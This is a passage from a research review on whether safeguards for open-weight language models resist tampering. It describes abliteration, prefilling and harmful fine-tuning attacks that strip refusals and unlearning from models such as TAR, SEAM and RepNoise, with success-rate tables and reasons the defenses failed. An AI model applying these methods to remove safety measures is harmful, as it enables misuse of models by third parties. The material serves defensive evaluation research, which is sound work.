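Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering with a model could predict how well it would resist adversarial prompts. Pruning, which removes some of the weights, and fine-tuning on harmless text were both useful predictors. They also used a statistical model to predict the success of the worst input-space attack from the results of four other attacks. The predictions were better when those four could include tampering, with the correlation rising from 0.77 to 0.83. Three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation in success across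 all eleven attacks, which suggests that the attacks work through related mechanisms.

Casper (2025), in *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, therefore concluded that a company that never releases its weights can still fine-tune its own model to get a cautious estimate of what an unforeseen prompt might bring out. But a good record against input-space attacks was poor evidence of tamper resistance, at least for the models tested, which all came from the same 8-billion-parameter original. Representation Rerouting looked almost perfect against prompts, at 28%, and rose to 66% under tampering.

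### Attacks that need no training

A safeguard that resists fine-tuning may still fail against other attacks, even if fine-tuning is usually the strongest. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two attacks that involve no training. They used them against TAR and SEAM, a safeguard meant to make a model lose its general abilities when someone fine-tunes it for harm.

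One was prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer so that it begins by agreeing. A company can block prefilling on a model it hosts, but not on a copy that someone else runs, so holding the weights also gives the attacker a wider choice of inputs. The other was abliteration, which compares the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests, finds a direction associated with refusal, and removes it from the weights. Abliteration is a form of tampering, but it needs no gradients and only 128 harmful and 128 harmless example prompts.

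The table shows how often each attack produced a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three sets of harmful requests.

| Requests | Safeguard | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% |
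| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% |

Kuo and colleagues summarize these attacks as raising success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96% across several models. TAR started higher on HarmBench, giving harmful answers 29% of the time with no attack. Its result under attack is also uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives 77% for what should be the same search. Prefilling alone had little effect on the larger models but worked better on smaller ones. On a 3-billion-parameter model with SEAM, the two attacks together succeeded 80% of the time.

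These figures allow the attacker many tries, because Kuo and colleagues ran up to 96 variants of abliteration and counted a request as answered if any variant worked. But a much smaller search was often enough. Against SEAM on AdvBench, a single variant picked using other requests succeeded 84% of the time. The attack also did little damage to the model. SEAM's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.0% to 61.5%, a loss that most utility floors would allow.

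In the table, TAR resisted abliteration much better than SEAM did. It also did better than the same model with only its ordinary refusal training, on which abliteration succeeded at least 85% of the time. Some of that resistance may come from the model being weaker, since TAR had already lowered its MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%. The resistance also depended on the setup. In a separate experiment on BeaverTails, TAR made fine-tuning less effective but left the model open to abliteration, an easier attack, which succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 50% for fine-tuning.

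SEAM and TAR aim to stop an attacker from training harmful behavior into a model. Kuo and colleagues argue that the attacker often doesn't need to, because the model learned the harmful material in its original training and only its refusals keep it from producing that material. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports similar weaknesses in three other models, including one with a self-destructive safeguard. Combining malicious system prompts with prefilling, or removing refusal from the model's internal representations, led to substantially more harmful answers.

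Kuo and colleagues also trained models against simulated abliteration. On the model without TAR or SEAM, this lowered abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65% but left fine-tuning's at about 77%. Combined with TAR, it brought fine-tuning's success rate down to 43% and abliteration's to 67%. Combining defenses can therefore make both attacks less successful, but an attacker who can choose either one would still succeed about two times out of three.

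### Is tamper resistance easy to test?

Researchers who agree that the weight holder has the advantage draw different conclusions about testing. Rando and colleagues think this advantage makes defenses harder to evaluate. With an image classifier, the tester has to check that the gradient with respect to the input is smooth and that following it leads to adversarial examples. With a model that is supposed to resist fine-tuning, the tester has to do the same in a far larger space. The tester also has to choose more settings, such as the size and number of training steps, and a bad choice can make a weak safeguard look strong.

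Fabien Roger, a researcher who works on tests of unlearning, takes nearly the opposite view. Roger expects fine-tuning to favor the attacker so heavily that even a modest effort succeeds, whereas attacking a model properly through prompts takes a lot of work. One reason is that developers can patch individual jailbreaks more easily than individual fine-tuning attacks. Roger considers robustness against someone with full access and decent resources "hopeless", and therefore expects less confusion about which safeguards work than there has been over jailbreaks.

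Roger's own work with Aghyad Deeb relies on this. They took facts that a model was supposed to have forgotten, fine-tuned the model on some of them and asked it about the others. The facts were independent, so learning some should not help with the rest unless the model still knew them. For the three sets of facts the model had learned in its original training, no unlearning technique they tested came close to halving the model's accuracy on the held-out questions. For a fourth set, which they had taught the model by fine-tuning, unlearning appeared to remove the information.

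The test works only if fine-tuning reliably brings out what a model knows. Roger acknowledges that a safeguard that resisted fine-tuning would undermine the test, so on this view testing is easy largely because the safeguards are weak. With a resistant safeguard, a developer could hide dangerous knowledge behind a password, and the model would pass the test with that knowledge still in its weights.

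The results so far give both sides some support. One training step undid most of the unlearning methods that Che and colleagues tried, which supports Roger. The developers of TAR and RepNoise tested their own methods but missed fairly ordinary changes to fine-tuning that defeat them, which supports Rando and colleagues. Kuo and colleagues provide a small example of how tests can miss successful attacks. When they attacked SEAM on HarmBench, they succeeded 8% of the time with one preselected variant of abliteration and 90% of the time when they allowed themselves five variants.

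The disagreement matters most when a safeguard survives an attack. A successful attack shows that a safeguard is unsound, however little effort it took, but how strongly a failed attack supports a safeguard depends on how often such attacks break unsound ones. Suppose that 10% of new safeguards are sound and that sound ones always pass. If a modest test exposes 95% of the unsound ones, as Roger's view would suggest, a safeguard that passes has a 69% chance of being sound. If the test exposes only half of them, the chance is 18%.

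The lower figure is probably the safer guide for a method like TAR, whose training includes simulated fine-tuning attacks. A safeguard trained against the usual test can pass it and still be weak against other attacks, as happened with abliteration. For ordinary unlearning and refusal training, Roger's optimism about testing looks justified, since quick attacks have repeatedly exposed these methods' weaknesses.

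Whether robustness is hopeless depends on how many resources the attacker is assumed to have. In April 2025, Casper estimated that the best defenses then available could resist fine-tuning on dozens of examples, a number almost anyone could exceed. An attacker can also train for much longer, until they are teaching the model the dangerous material themselves.

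## Where does breaking a safeguard end and retraining the model begin?

Fine-tuning has no natural stopping point, and an attacker who trains for long enough is retraining the model rather than just removing a safeguard. A fair test of tamper resistance therefore has to limit the attacker. In work on adversarial images, the perturbation budget sets this limit. No limit on weight changes has worked as well so far.

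### What the perturbation budget provided

If an attacker can change an input only slightly, its correct label stays the same, so any change in the classifier's answer is an error. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that real attackers have more freedom. Someone writing malware can change any amount of the program as long as it still works. But a classifier that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail against a freer attacker too, so any robust classifier has to pass this test, even though it is artificial.

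A fixed budget also makes claims precise enough to refute. If developers claim robustness up to 8/255, an attack that needs 20/255 doesn't refute that claim. Carlini and colleagues want attackers to respect the stated limit. Teams that use the same budget on the same images can also compare scores, as they do on the RobustBench leaderboard.

Studies of tamper resistance have no common unit for the amount of fine-tuning in an attack. Che and colleagues' main fine-tuning attacks ran for at most 16 steps. Qi and colleagues cite claims that TAR resists 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and that RepNoise resists fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. It is hard to say which claim is stronger, because one is measured in steps and the other in examples.

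The perturbation budget limits how far the attacker can change the picture, but not how long they can search for a change that works. Athalye and colleagues see no point in capping search time. Even with unlimited computing power, the attacker has to submit a picture within the budget. A large enough budget is meaningless, though. If each pixel value can move by half its range, the attacker can turn any picture solid gray, and no classifier can do better than guess.

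### A guarantee for images

Because the permitted pictures form a fixed set, a defender can sometimes prove that none of them will change the label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter did this for ImageNet in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). ImageNet was too difficult for other certified defenses at the time.

Randomized smoothing replaces a single classification with a vote. A program makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, classifies every copy and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and $p_B$ the probability that it gets the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote stays the same for every picture closer to the original than

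$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel value, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

Suppose σ is 0.5, and 90% of the noisy copies are labeled "washing machine" and the other 10% "oven". Then R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. An attacker could reach that distance by changing a single pixel value by 163 of its 255 steps, or many values by much less. With a 99% to 1% split, R would rise to 1.16.

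The proof works because altering the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily when the shift is small compared with σ. In the example, a shift of 0.3 could reduce the share of "washing machine" votes to 75% at worst. The share could not fall to 50%, where the result might flip, until the shift reached 0.64. These bounds don't depend on how the network works inside or how the attacker searches.

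The certified distances are small. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' best classifiers were correct and certified for 49% of pictures at a distance of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. The leaderboard's ImageNet budget of 4/255 per pixel value lets an attacker move a 224 by 224 picture farther, by up to 6.1. The noise also lowers accuracy. The classifier behind the 12% figure gets only 44% of unaltered pictures right. Carlini and colleagues add that such proofs cover only the pictures someone has checked.

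### Distance between weights

The same mathematics works when the noise is added to the weights. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) uses it to protect watermarks in image classifiers. A watermark here is a set of odd answers that the owner deliberately trains into the network, such as a fixed wrong label for any picture with certain text printed over it. If someone else's model gives the same answers, it is probably a stolen copy. To remove the watermark, a thief has to change the weights without ruining the model, much as an attacker would to remove a safeguard.

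To check for the watermark, the owner makes thousands of copies of the model, adds random noise to the weights of each, and measures how many of the odd answers each copy gives. The score is the median of these results. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and a thief moves the weights by less than 1, the theorem guarantees that the median after the change will be no lower than the 16th percentile before it. On CIFAR-10, this guaranteed a score of at least 51%.

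Bansal and colleagues also wanted to know how large a distance was worth certifying, so they searched at each distance for the weight change that most reduced the classifier's ordinary accuracy.

| Distance moved | Guaranteed watermark score | Ordinary accuracy after the most damaging change found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 85.8% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 80.5% |
| 1.0 | 51% | 67.1% |
| 1.2 | 5% | 56.1% |
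| 1.8 | None | 8.4% |

On CIFAR-10, 8.4% is no better than guessing, so Bansal and colleagues consider it meaningless to certify distances above 1.8. By that standard, their certificates cover much of the useful range. But one pass of fine-tuning through the thief's data moved the weights by 2.85 at a low learning rate (which sets how far each step moves the weights) and by almost 20 at a rate ten times higher. They estimate that an ordinary attack moves the weights out of the certified region within 0.03 to 0.3 of a pass.

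A small change to the weights in the worst direction ruins the classifier, while fine-tuning can move them ten times as far in directions chosen to keep it working. A limit of 1.8 on that distance would therefore allow changes that leave the thief with a useless model and forbid ordinary fine-tuning. The watermarks often lasted much longer than the certificates guaranteed, so the guarantee is also a poor guide to how long a real attack takes.

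Weights have no fixed scale either. *Removing Information Content* (Rosati et al.) uses the fact that some weights in a language model affect its output only through their product. If two such weights are 2 and 3, an attacker can change them to 20 and 0.3. The weights have moved by about 18, but their product is still 6 and the model behaves exactly as before. By contrast, a change of 8/255 to a pixel is always a small change in brightness.

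A smoothing certificate for a safeguard also wouldn't apply to someone misusing a language model, because it would cover noisy copies and they would run the model without noise. Watermarks avoid this problem because the owner runs the check and can add the noise.

### Training steps

Counting steps is easier than interpreting distances, and developers often state their claims in steps. But a step isn't a fixed amount of training. Qi and colleagues list two of the TAR team's attacks that ran for 1,000 steps, one with 32 examples per step and the other with 64, so the second processed twice as much text.

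The scale of the weights also matters. Rosati and colleagues found that a small language model that had been through an unlearning procedure regained the lost ability after 280 steps of fine-tuning. When they rescaled some of its weights before fine-tuning, in the way just described, its outputs stayed the same but the attack took only 25 steps. They ran this comparison only once, but a drop that large shows that a step count may measure little about the safeguard itself.

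In research on images, limiting an attack's steps is usually a testing mistake. Carlini and colleagues write that attacks with a perturbation limit of 8/255 generally stop improving within 100 or 1,000 steps, and they recommend doubling the number to check that success doesn't rise. They see few realistic cases where an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. Someone who downloads a language model also decides how long to train it, so the same check seems reasonable for fine-tuning.

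### Fifteen defenses and a longer attack

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied that check to defenses against harmful fine-tuning. They first reviewed fifteen methods, whose training objectives reduce to four templates. Some methods are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behavior, while others let it learn but are meant to destroy its general ability in the process.

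| Template | What the defender trains for | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | Safe behavior that survives limited changes to the weights or activations | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
| Information removal | Internal features that give harmful training nothing to build on | RepNoise, part of KT-IPA |
| Look-ahead | A chosen outcome after a short simulated attack | Booster, Antibody, MLAC, TAR, CTRAP, part of KT-IPA |
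| Coupling | A link that makes harmful training damage general ability | SEAM, SDD |

The robust basin is Mądry and colleagues' formula moved from pictures to models. Its main term is

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta),$$

where $L_{\text{align}}$ is low when the model is both safe and useful, and Δ is a set of limited changes. The defender looks for weights θ that keep this worst case low. In the image contest, the rules also hold the attacker to the permitted set. Here the defender chooses Δ during training, but after release the attacker can go beyond it. Zloczower and colleagues make the same objection to the other templates, which prepare the model for a short attack, for the features present at release or for a particular link between harmful and harmless behavior. Nothing enforces any of these once the attacker has the weights.

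They then tested six of the methods (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The attack was ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on 9,000 harmful questions and answers, with three passes through the data and 3,375 steps in total. They repeated it at three learning rates, which made 72 runs on defended models. At 21 points in each run, an automated judge rated the usefulness of the model's answers to 1,000 other harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, and they tested the model's general ability with 600 multiple-choice questions.

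The model's harmfulness rose from release to the end of the run in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.372. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one reached 0.528. At the same learning rate, the harmfulness of Llama-2 defended with Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393 while the model's general ability improved.

The count of 72 out of 72 is weaker evidence than it seems, because any rise in harmfulness counted as a successful attack, and the smallest was only 0.022. VAA on the model Zephyr never scored above 0.069 for harmfulness at any learning rate, but the defense reduced general ability, which started at 0.425 compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr. In other runs, the attacker got a harmful but less capable model. For example, VAA on Qwen3 ended at 0.241 for harmfulness at the highest learning rate, while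 its general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255. If a successful attack also had to keep general ability above a set minimum, some of these runs would count as failures.

Zloczower and colleagues conclude that current defenses mostly delay harmful fine-tuning. The delay was often short. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over about the same stretch of training as in the undefended models, so the attacker needed little extra training. The evidence is limited because they ran each setting once, tested no method based on information removal, and left out TAR and SEAM. They also adapted one of the six methods, SAM-unlearning, to refusals, although it was designed to remove biology knowledge.

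None of these attacks came close to retraining the model. The model processed 27,000 examples, counting repeats, of at most 512 tokens each, or fewer than 14 million tokens in total. If a safeguard fails after so little training, its developer can't reasonably object that the attacker rebuilt the model.

### The retraining ceiling

The argument about 100 and 1,000 steps has a limit, because fine-tuning can keep changing the model as steps are added. An attack on a picture, by contrast, stops improving once it finds the worst permitted picture, so extra steps don't hurt a sound defense. Going from one hour of fine-tuning to ten won't stop a determined attacker, but after enough tenfold increases the attacker is spending as much as it would take to train a new model.

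Let C(θ) be the cost of the cheapest successful attack on the released weights θ, and let C₀ be the cost of getting an equally harmful and equally able model without using them. One option open to every attacker is to ignore the release and take the other route. It follows that, for any safeguard at all,

$$C(\theta)\le C_0.$$

This gives a precise meaning to the complaint that no safeguard survives unlimited compute. The complaint is true, because an attacker with unlimited compute, the necessary data and enough skill could train a model from scratch. But it would be true of even a perfect safeguard, so it is not a criticism of any particular one. A certified image classifier, by contrast, does withstand unlimited compute as long as the attacker stays within the certified distance. Training an equivalent model from scratch is therefore the counterpart of the solid gray picture, because both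 mark the point beyond which the test no longer measures the defense.

The ceiling, C₀, may be lower than the cost of the original training. If another developer releases a comparable model with no safeguard, C₀ falls to the cost of downloading that model. C₀ also falls as training gets cheaper, even if the safeguard hasn't changed.

Below the ceiling, the ratio of C(θ) to C₀ measures how much of the work the safeguard forces the attacker to redo. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered training data, provides numbers for one such calculation. Its models trained on 550 billion tokens, and the longest fine-tuning attacks used about 300 million:

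$$\frac{300\text{ million}}{550\text{ billion}}\approx 0.00055=0.055\%.$$

Each token takes roughly the same amount of compute when all the weights are trained, so this is also a rough estimate of the attack's share of the original compute. An attack that succeeds at that budget is clearly tampering and not retraining. If it fails, almost the whole range is still untested. An attacker using 1% of the original compute could train on 5.5 billion tokens, about 18 times as many. An attack with 1,000 times the tested budget would use 300 billion tokens, more than half of the original run, and another tenfold increase would take it far past the ceiling.

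Money and compute are the most practical limits for a developer who wants to discourage misuse, because they relate to what attackers can afford. But the cost of one successful run leaves out the failed runs before it and the time spent choosing the settings. It also overstates the cost to everyone else, because the first successful attacker can publish the altered weights.

A small amount of fine-tuning also doesn't show that the attacker was undoing a safeguard. Suppose two people each fine-tune a model on a million tokens. One uses general biology text, and the model regains dangerous knowledge that unlearning had hidden. The other uses a manual containing that knowledge, so they already had it without the model.

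### What the attacker already has

Limiting the amount of data an attacker can use won't separate those two people, though some other limit on the data might. Ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous ability of models edited with RMU, and a single page can teach a model a fact it never knew. A limit that allows enough data to undo the safeguard therefore also allows enough to teach the model something new.

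The content of the data matters more, and testers have to judge it against what they measure afterward. If the training text contains the answers to the test, a high score shows only that the model can learn. The line is different for refusal training because the model usually has the harmful knowledge already. Examples of harmful answers mainly teach it to comply, so using them is fair. They are also easy to get. Zloczower and colleagues took theirs from BeaverTails, a public collection.

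A ban on certain data can therefore help testers find out what a model still knows, even though no real attacker would obey it. To estimate the risk of misuse, testers have to assume that attackers will use whatever data they can find.

### Claims with stated limits

No single limit settles what counts as fair, but a developer can instead say exactly what the safeguard withstands, as Qi and colleagues recommend. They argue that anyone who claims general, durable protection has to test against every kind of weight change an attacker might use. A developer making a narrower claim can state its limits, just as the TL-15 rating for safes specifies the burglar's skill, tools and time.

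The limits should correspond to something the attacker lacks. Fifteen minutes is a sensible rating for a safe because a guard or the police may arrive. Nobody interrupts a person fine-tuning a model at home, so a limit on time or steps needs another justification, such as the cost of computing. The RepNoise paper reports tests at a range of learning rates and acknowledges that higher ones could break the defense, but an attacker can raise the learning rate at no extra cost.

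Rosati and colleagues' measure of resistance, the smallest number of updates with which any attack in a family reaches a target loss, gives the narrow claim a more mathematical form. To define an attack A, the developer specifies which weights it trains, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates), the step sizes and how it samples its data. If τ(θ; A) is the number of updates that A needs, the measure for a family of attacks 𝔄 is

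$$\tau_{\mathfrak A}(\theta)=\inf_{A\in\mathfrak A}\tau(\theta;A).$$

A certificate proves that this number is at least some value N. A successful experiment shows only that it is no higher than the number of updates used. If the family lets attackers rescale the weights first, the certificate has to hold for whichever version they can reach that recovers in the fewest updates. One small model recovered in 280 updates before rescaling and 25 after, so no valid certificate for it could have an N above 25. Rosati and colleagues count updates only after any such preparation, so a claim about the total work has to add the preparation separately.

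This kind of claim is as precise as a perturbation budget, but its usefulness depends on which training procedures the family includes. If a proof covers only one optimizer at one learning rate, an attacker can easily avoid it by changing either. A very broad family would include training from scratch, so N could not exceed the number of updates that takes.

### Recovering knowledge and teaching it

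A claim can also be about whether the knowledge is gone, rather than how much effort it takes to recover. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) define removal by what the weights would be if the truth had been different. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has fully removed that fact, the final weights should differ only by chance from those of a model whose training data gave 1949. Nobody could then work out the year from the weights.

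Earlier tests often measured how quickly a model relearned facts it was supposed to have forgotten. Deeb and Roger point out that this measure has no reliable baseline. If accuracy returns after 50 steps, the facts may still have been in the weights, or they may be easy to learn. A defense that slows fine-tuning would also score better on such a test, even if all the knowledge were still in the weights.

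Their held-out-facts test avoids this problem. The attacker fine-tunes on some of the forgotten facts (T), and the tester asks about other, independent ones (V). Training on T can't teach V, so it can only undo whatever was suppressing both. In each run they trained on 628 facts and tested on 157 others. As a check, they used invented names with random birth years. A model that had never seen any of them scored at most 31.2% on the held-out names, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

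They summarized the results as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the unlearned model after training on }T}{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the original model after training on }T}.$$

The tests covered RMU, Gradient Difference and a method that trains the model on wrong answers, each set so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%. For facts learned in the original training, every recovery rate was above 88%. These rates can overstate how much information survived, because guessing also earns points. A model with no knowledge would score about 25%, so if the original model scored 80%, the recovery rate would still be 31%.

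That makes the birth-year result more impressive than it looks. The model had learned the birth years by fine-tuning, and after two of the three unlearning methods the recovery rate was below 35%, about what complete removal would produce. After the third, RMU, the rate was still high. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in fine-tuning are easier to erase, and they recommend testing on facts from the original training.

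The test also recovered knowledge that they had hidden on purpose. They built a model that suppressed some people's birth years but still gave others, and its accuracy on the suppressed years was 35%. Retraining on some of the suppressed years raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. Against RepNoise, they tried a wide range of learning rates and training lengths and recovered the original model's accuracy.

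Because training on T can't teach the model V, the tester doesn't need to cap the attacker's steps or compute to keep the test fair. However long the attacker trains, recovering V shows that the facts were still in the weights. In that respect, the held-out-facts test resembles the perturbation budget more closely than the other limits do. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the facts are gone, since a method that hid each fact in a separate part of the network might pass with all of them intact.

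The test also covers only part of what developers want from a safeguard. It requires a set of facts where learning some doesn't help the model with the others. Skills don't meet that requirement. For example, practice on some programming problems improves performance on others, so a tester couldn't tell whether the model had recovered a skill or been taught it. The test also doesn't show whether refusals are durable, because refusal training usually leaves the knowledge in place. And even if a model passes, an attacker who has the missing facts can still add them and use the model's general ability to apply them.

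## Do tamper-resistant safeguards fail for the same reasons?

Some tamper-resistant safeguards have failed for the same reasons as many image defenses. They disrupted the attacker's search without removing the weakness, or their developers tried too few attacks. Most of the detailed evidence comes from TAR and RepNoise, two methods whose developers released trained models that others could attack. Models trained with either method also retained knowledge that the training was supposed to remove, a failure with no real counterpart in image classification.

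### How TAR works

TAR exposes a model to simulated fine-tuning attacks before release and adjusts the weights so those attacks fail. In their main experiments, Tamirisa and colleagues applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. They used a forget set of text on a hazardous subject, such as biosecurity, and a retain set of text the model should still handle well.

Training begins with a safeguard that doesn't have to resist tampering itself. Each layer of a model turns every token into a list of numbers called activations. Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to push its activations on forget-set text toward random directions, with a fixed direction for each token, while still predicting retain-set text correctly. This step alone lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 70.5% to 27.3%, close to guessing. Fine-tuning attacks then raised it to an average of 61.6%.

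The second stage is meant to make the safeguard last. It repeats this cycle 750 times:

1. The program runs a simulated attack on the current weights, fine-tuning them for 64 steps on data that an attacker might use. This is the inner loop.
2. At regular points along the attack, it measures how evenly the altered model spreads its predictions on hazardous text. The most even spread gives every token the same probability, so the model is only guessing.
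3. It works out which change to the altered weights would make the predictions more even, and applies that change to the weights from before the attack. This is the outer update, which also includes a term that preserves general ability.

The next cycle starts from the updated weights. If A is a simulated attack and A(θ) the weights it produces, the whole procedure tries to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(A(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

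$L_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked model is still guessing about the hazardous subject, and $L_{\text{retain}}$ is low when the released model is still useful. The two λ values weight these goals and were 4 and 1 for biology.

TAR's objective looks like Mądry and colleagues' formula with weights in place of pixels, but it averages over attacks where theirs takes the maximum. TAR samples from a list of attacks that its developers wrote, so a strong attack that isn't on the list has no direct influence on the result.

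The third step also uses a shortcut. Calculating exactly how a small change to the starting weights would alter the outcome of 64 training steps takes a lot of computation, so Tamirisa and colleagues treat the attack as a fixed shift. If the attack moved the weights from θ to θ + d, they assume it would still add d after a small change to θ. A real attack would take a somewhat different path from the new starting point.

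### From thousands of steps to hundreds

In the first version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that attackers could not remove the safeguard "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". They ran 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps, after which the average WMDP-Bio score was 31.3%. In the later version, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps and report an average of 35.2% across 26 attacks, which use 500 steps by default. The four other methods in the same comparison ended between 61% and 66%.

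The change followed outside tests by Qi and colleagues, which led the TAR team to find two mistakes. First, standard software had not applied the team's shuffling settings to the training data, so the test attacks presented the data only in orders that the simulated attacks had already used. With proper shuffling, the protection still held consistently for 500 steps but varied widely by 1,000. Second, the retain set contained a lot of hazardous biology. Qi and colleagues had noticed the effect of this in the first released model, which scored above 45% on WMDP-Bio when they put the questions in the usual chat format. A retrained model no longer had that weakness.

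In tests on three hazardous subjects, TAR lowered the model's accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 points. The version of TAR that protects refusals was much less effective. After fine-tuning attacks, the model protected this way complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

### RepNoise

RepNoise is simpler because it involves no simulated attack. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, trained a model with a loss made of three parts:

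$$L=L_{\text{harmless}}+\alpha L_{\text{noise}}-\beta L_{\text{harmful}}.$$

The first part keeps the model good at harmless text. The middle part pushes the activations on harmful text toward random noise in every layer. The last part has a minus sign, so training makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers. The weights α and β set the strength of the middle and last parts. Without the noise part, most of the change happened in the final layers, and fine-tuning quickly undid it.

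RepNoise's developers tested the method on Llama-2-7B-chat, using an automated classifier that rates the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.05 before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples, the undefended model scored between 0.47 and 0.74, and the RepNoise model between 0.08 and 0.13. The defense hardly changed the model's general knowledge. The developers acknowledge that, besides higher learning rates, more data could still defeat the defense, as could harmful questions from a different collection than the one used to build it.

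### The same attacks with five seeds

Qi and colleagues repeated the original attacks on both methods with five random seeds each, using the released models and the developers' code and settings. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples.

The original RepNoise tests had no randomness, because the code always presented the examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, the most successful of the five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one at two of the three learning rates.

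For TAR, they reran three of the original attacks, each lasting 1,000 steps. Before the attacks, the model scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that the third raised the score to about 45%. In the reruns, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%. The original figures fell within the range of the new results, so the developers hadn't misreported anything, but had happened to see some of the attacks' less successful runs.

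An attacker can try several times and keep the best model. If a single run succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

$$1-(1-q)^5.$$

If q is 30%, the safeguard would survive most individual runs, but an attacker who pays for five independent runs would have an 83% chance of breaking it.

Averaging over different attacks can hide failures too. Of the 28 attacks in TAR's first biology results, 20 used the same dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, which largely defeated the safeguard even in the developers' own tests. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model scoring 25% and two bring it to 65%. The average is under 28%, which looks like success, but an attacker would choose one of the two that worked.

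### Very large gradients at the start

Qi and colleagues also examined why some attacks on TAR failed. In those runs, extremely large gradients made the loss jump during the first few steps. They suspect that the resulting updates were large enough to damage the model before it could recover the hazardous knowledge.

To check this, they designed an attack that keeps the early updates small but uses the same data and number of steps (1,000) as one of the original attacks. The spike largely disappeared, the loss fell smoothly, and the model recovered most of its WMDP-Bio score in every run. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the first few steps, because the new attack also made the later updates smaller, but it is still good evidence that much of the apparent protection came from unstable training.

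TAR's failure closely resembles that of image classifiers with obfuscated gradients, especially exploding ones. Weights that restored the knowledge could be reached within 1,000 steps, but the usual search overshot them. In both cases, attackers succeeded by fixing the search, without a larger budget.

Tamirisa and colleagues had run into a similar problem while developing TAR. An earlier version trained the model to maximize the attacker's loss, but the loss exploded for the first few steps of the simulated attack and then stayed low. They switched to rewarding predictions spread evenly across tokens, which kept the loss high throughout the simulated attack. In one of their 1,000-step tests, the loss never fell below 7, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 1,100. They took this as a sign that the method was working as intended. But the loss could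 also stay high and flat if the attacker's first few updates had wrecked the model, so the curve alone can't show which happened.

A failed fine-tuning run can ruin the attacker's copy of the model, whereas a failed search for an adversarial image leaves the classifier unchanged. Tamirisa and colleagues found that when TAR kept the hazardous score low after an attack, the model's general ability was also low. They consider that acceptable because keeping the model useful is the attacker's problem. But the attacker still has the original download and can start again with smaller updates.

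### Knowledge that was still there

Qi and colleagues largely undid both safeguards without using harmful data. They fine-tuned the RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples, and it largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. They also fine-tuned the TAR model on its own retain set, biology text covering knowledge the safeguard was never meant to remove, and its WMDP-Bio score largely recovered. The retain set should not have taught the model the hazardous material, so most of that knowledge must have survived in the weights.

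Rosati and colleagues, who developed RepNoise, had reason to think otherwise. They trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless text using only the model's activations, and these were less accurate on the RepNoise model than on the original. But lower accuracy shows only that the information is harder to extract with simple classifiers. They also found that harmful fine-tuning did not make the classifiers more accurate, and concluded that such fine-tuning draws on information the model already has.

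Image defenses don't have this problem, because they make no claim to remove knowledge.

### Slowing an attack with curvature

If disrupted training explains some of the protection, a developer might try to disrupt training on purpose. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, by RepNoise lead author Domenic Rosati and colleagues, works out how much this approach can achieve.

Their analysis relies on the curvature of the loss, which describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Consider a model with two weights, a and b, and the loss

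$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(La^2+b^2\right).$$

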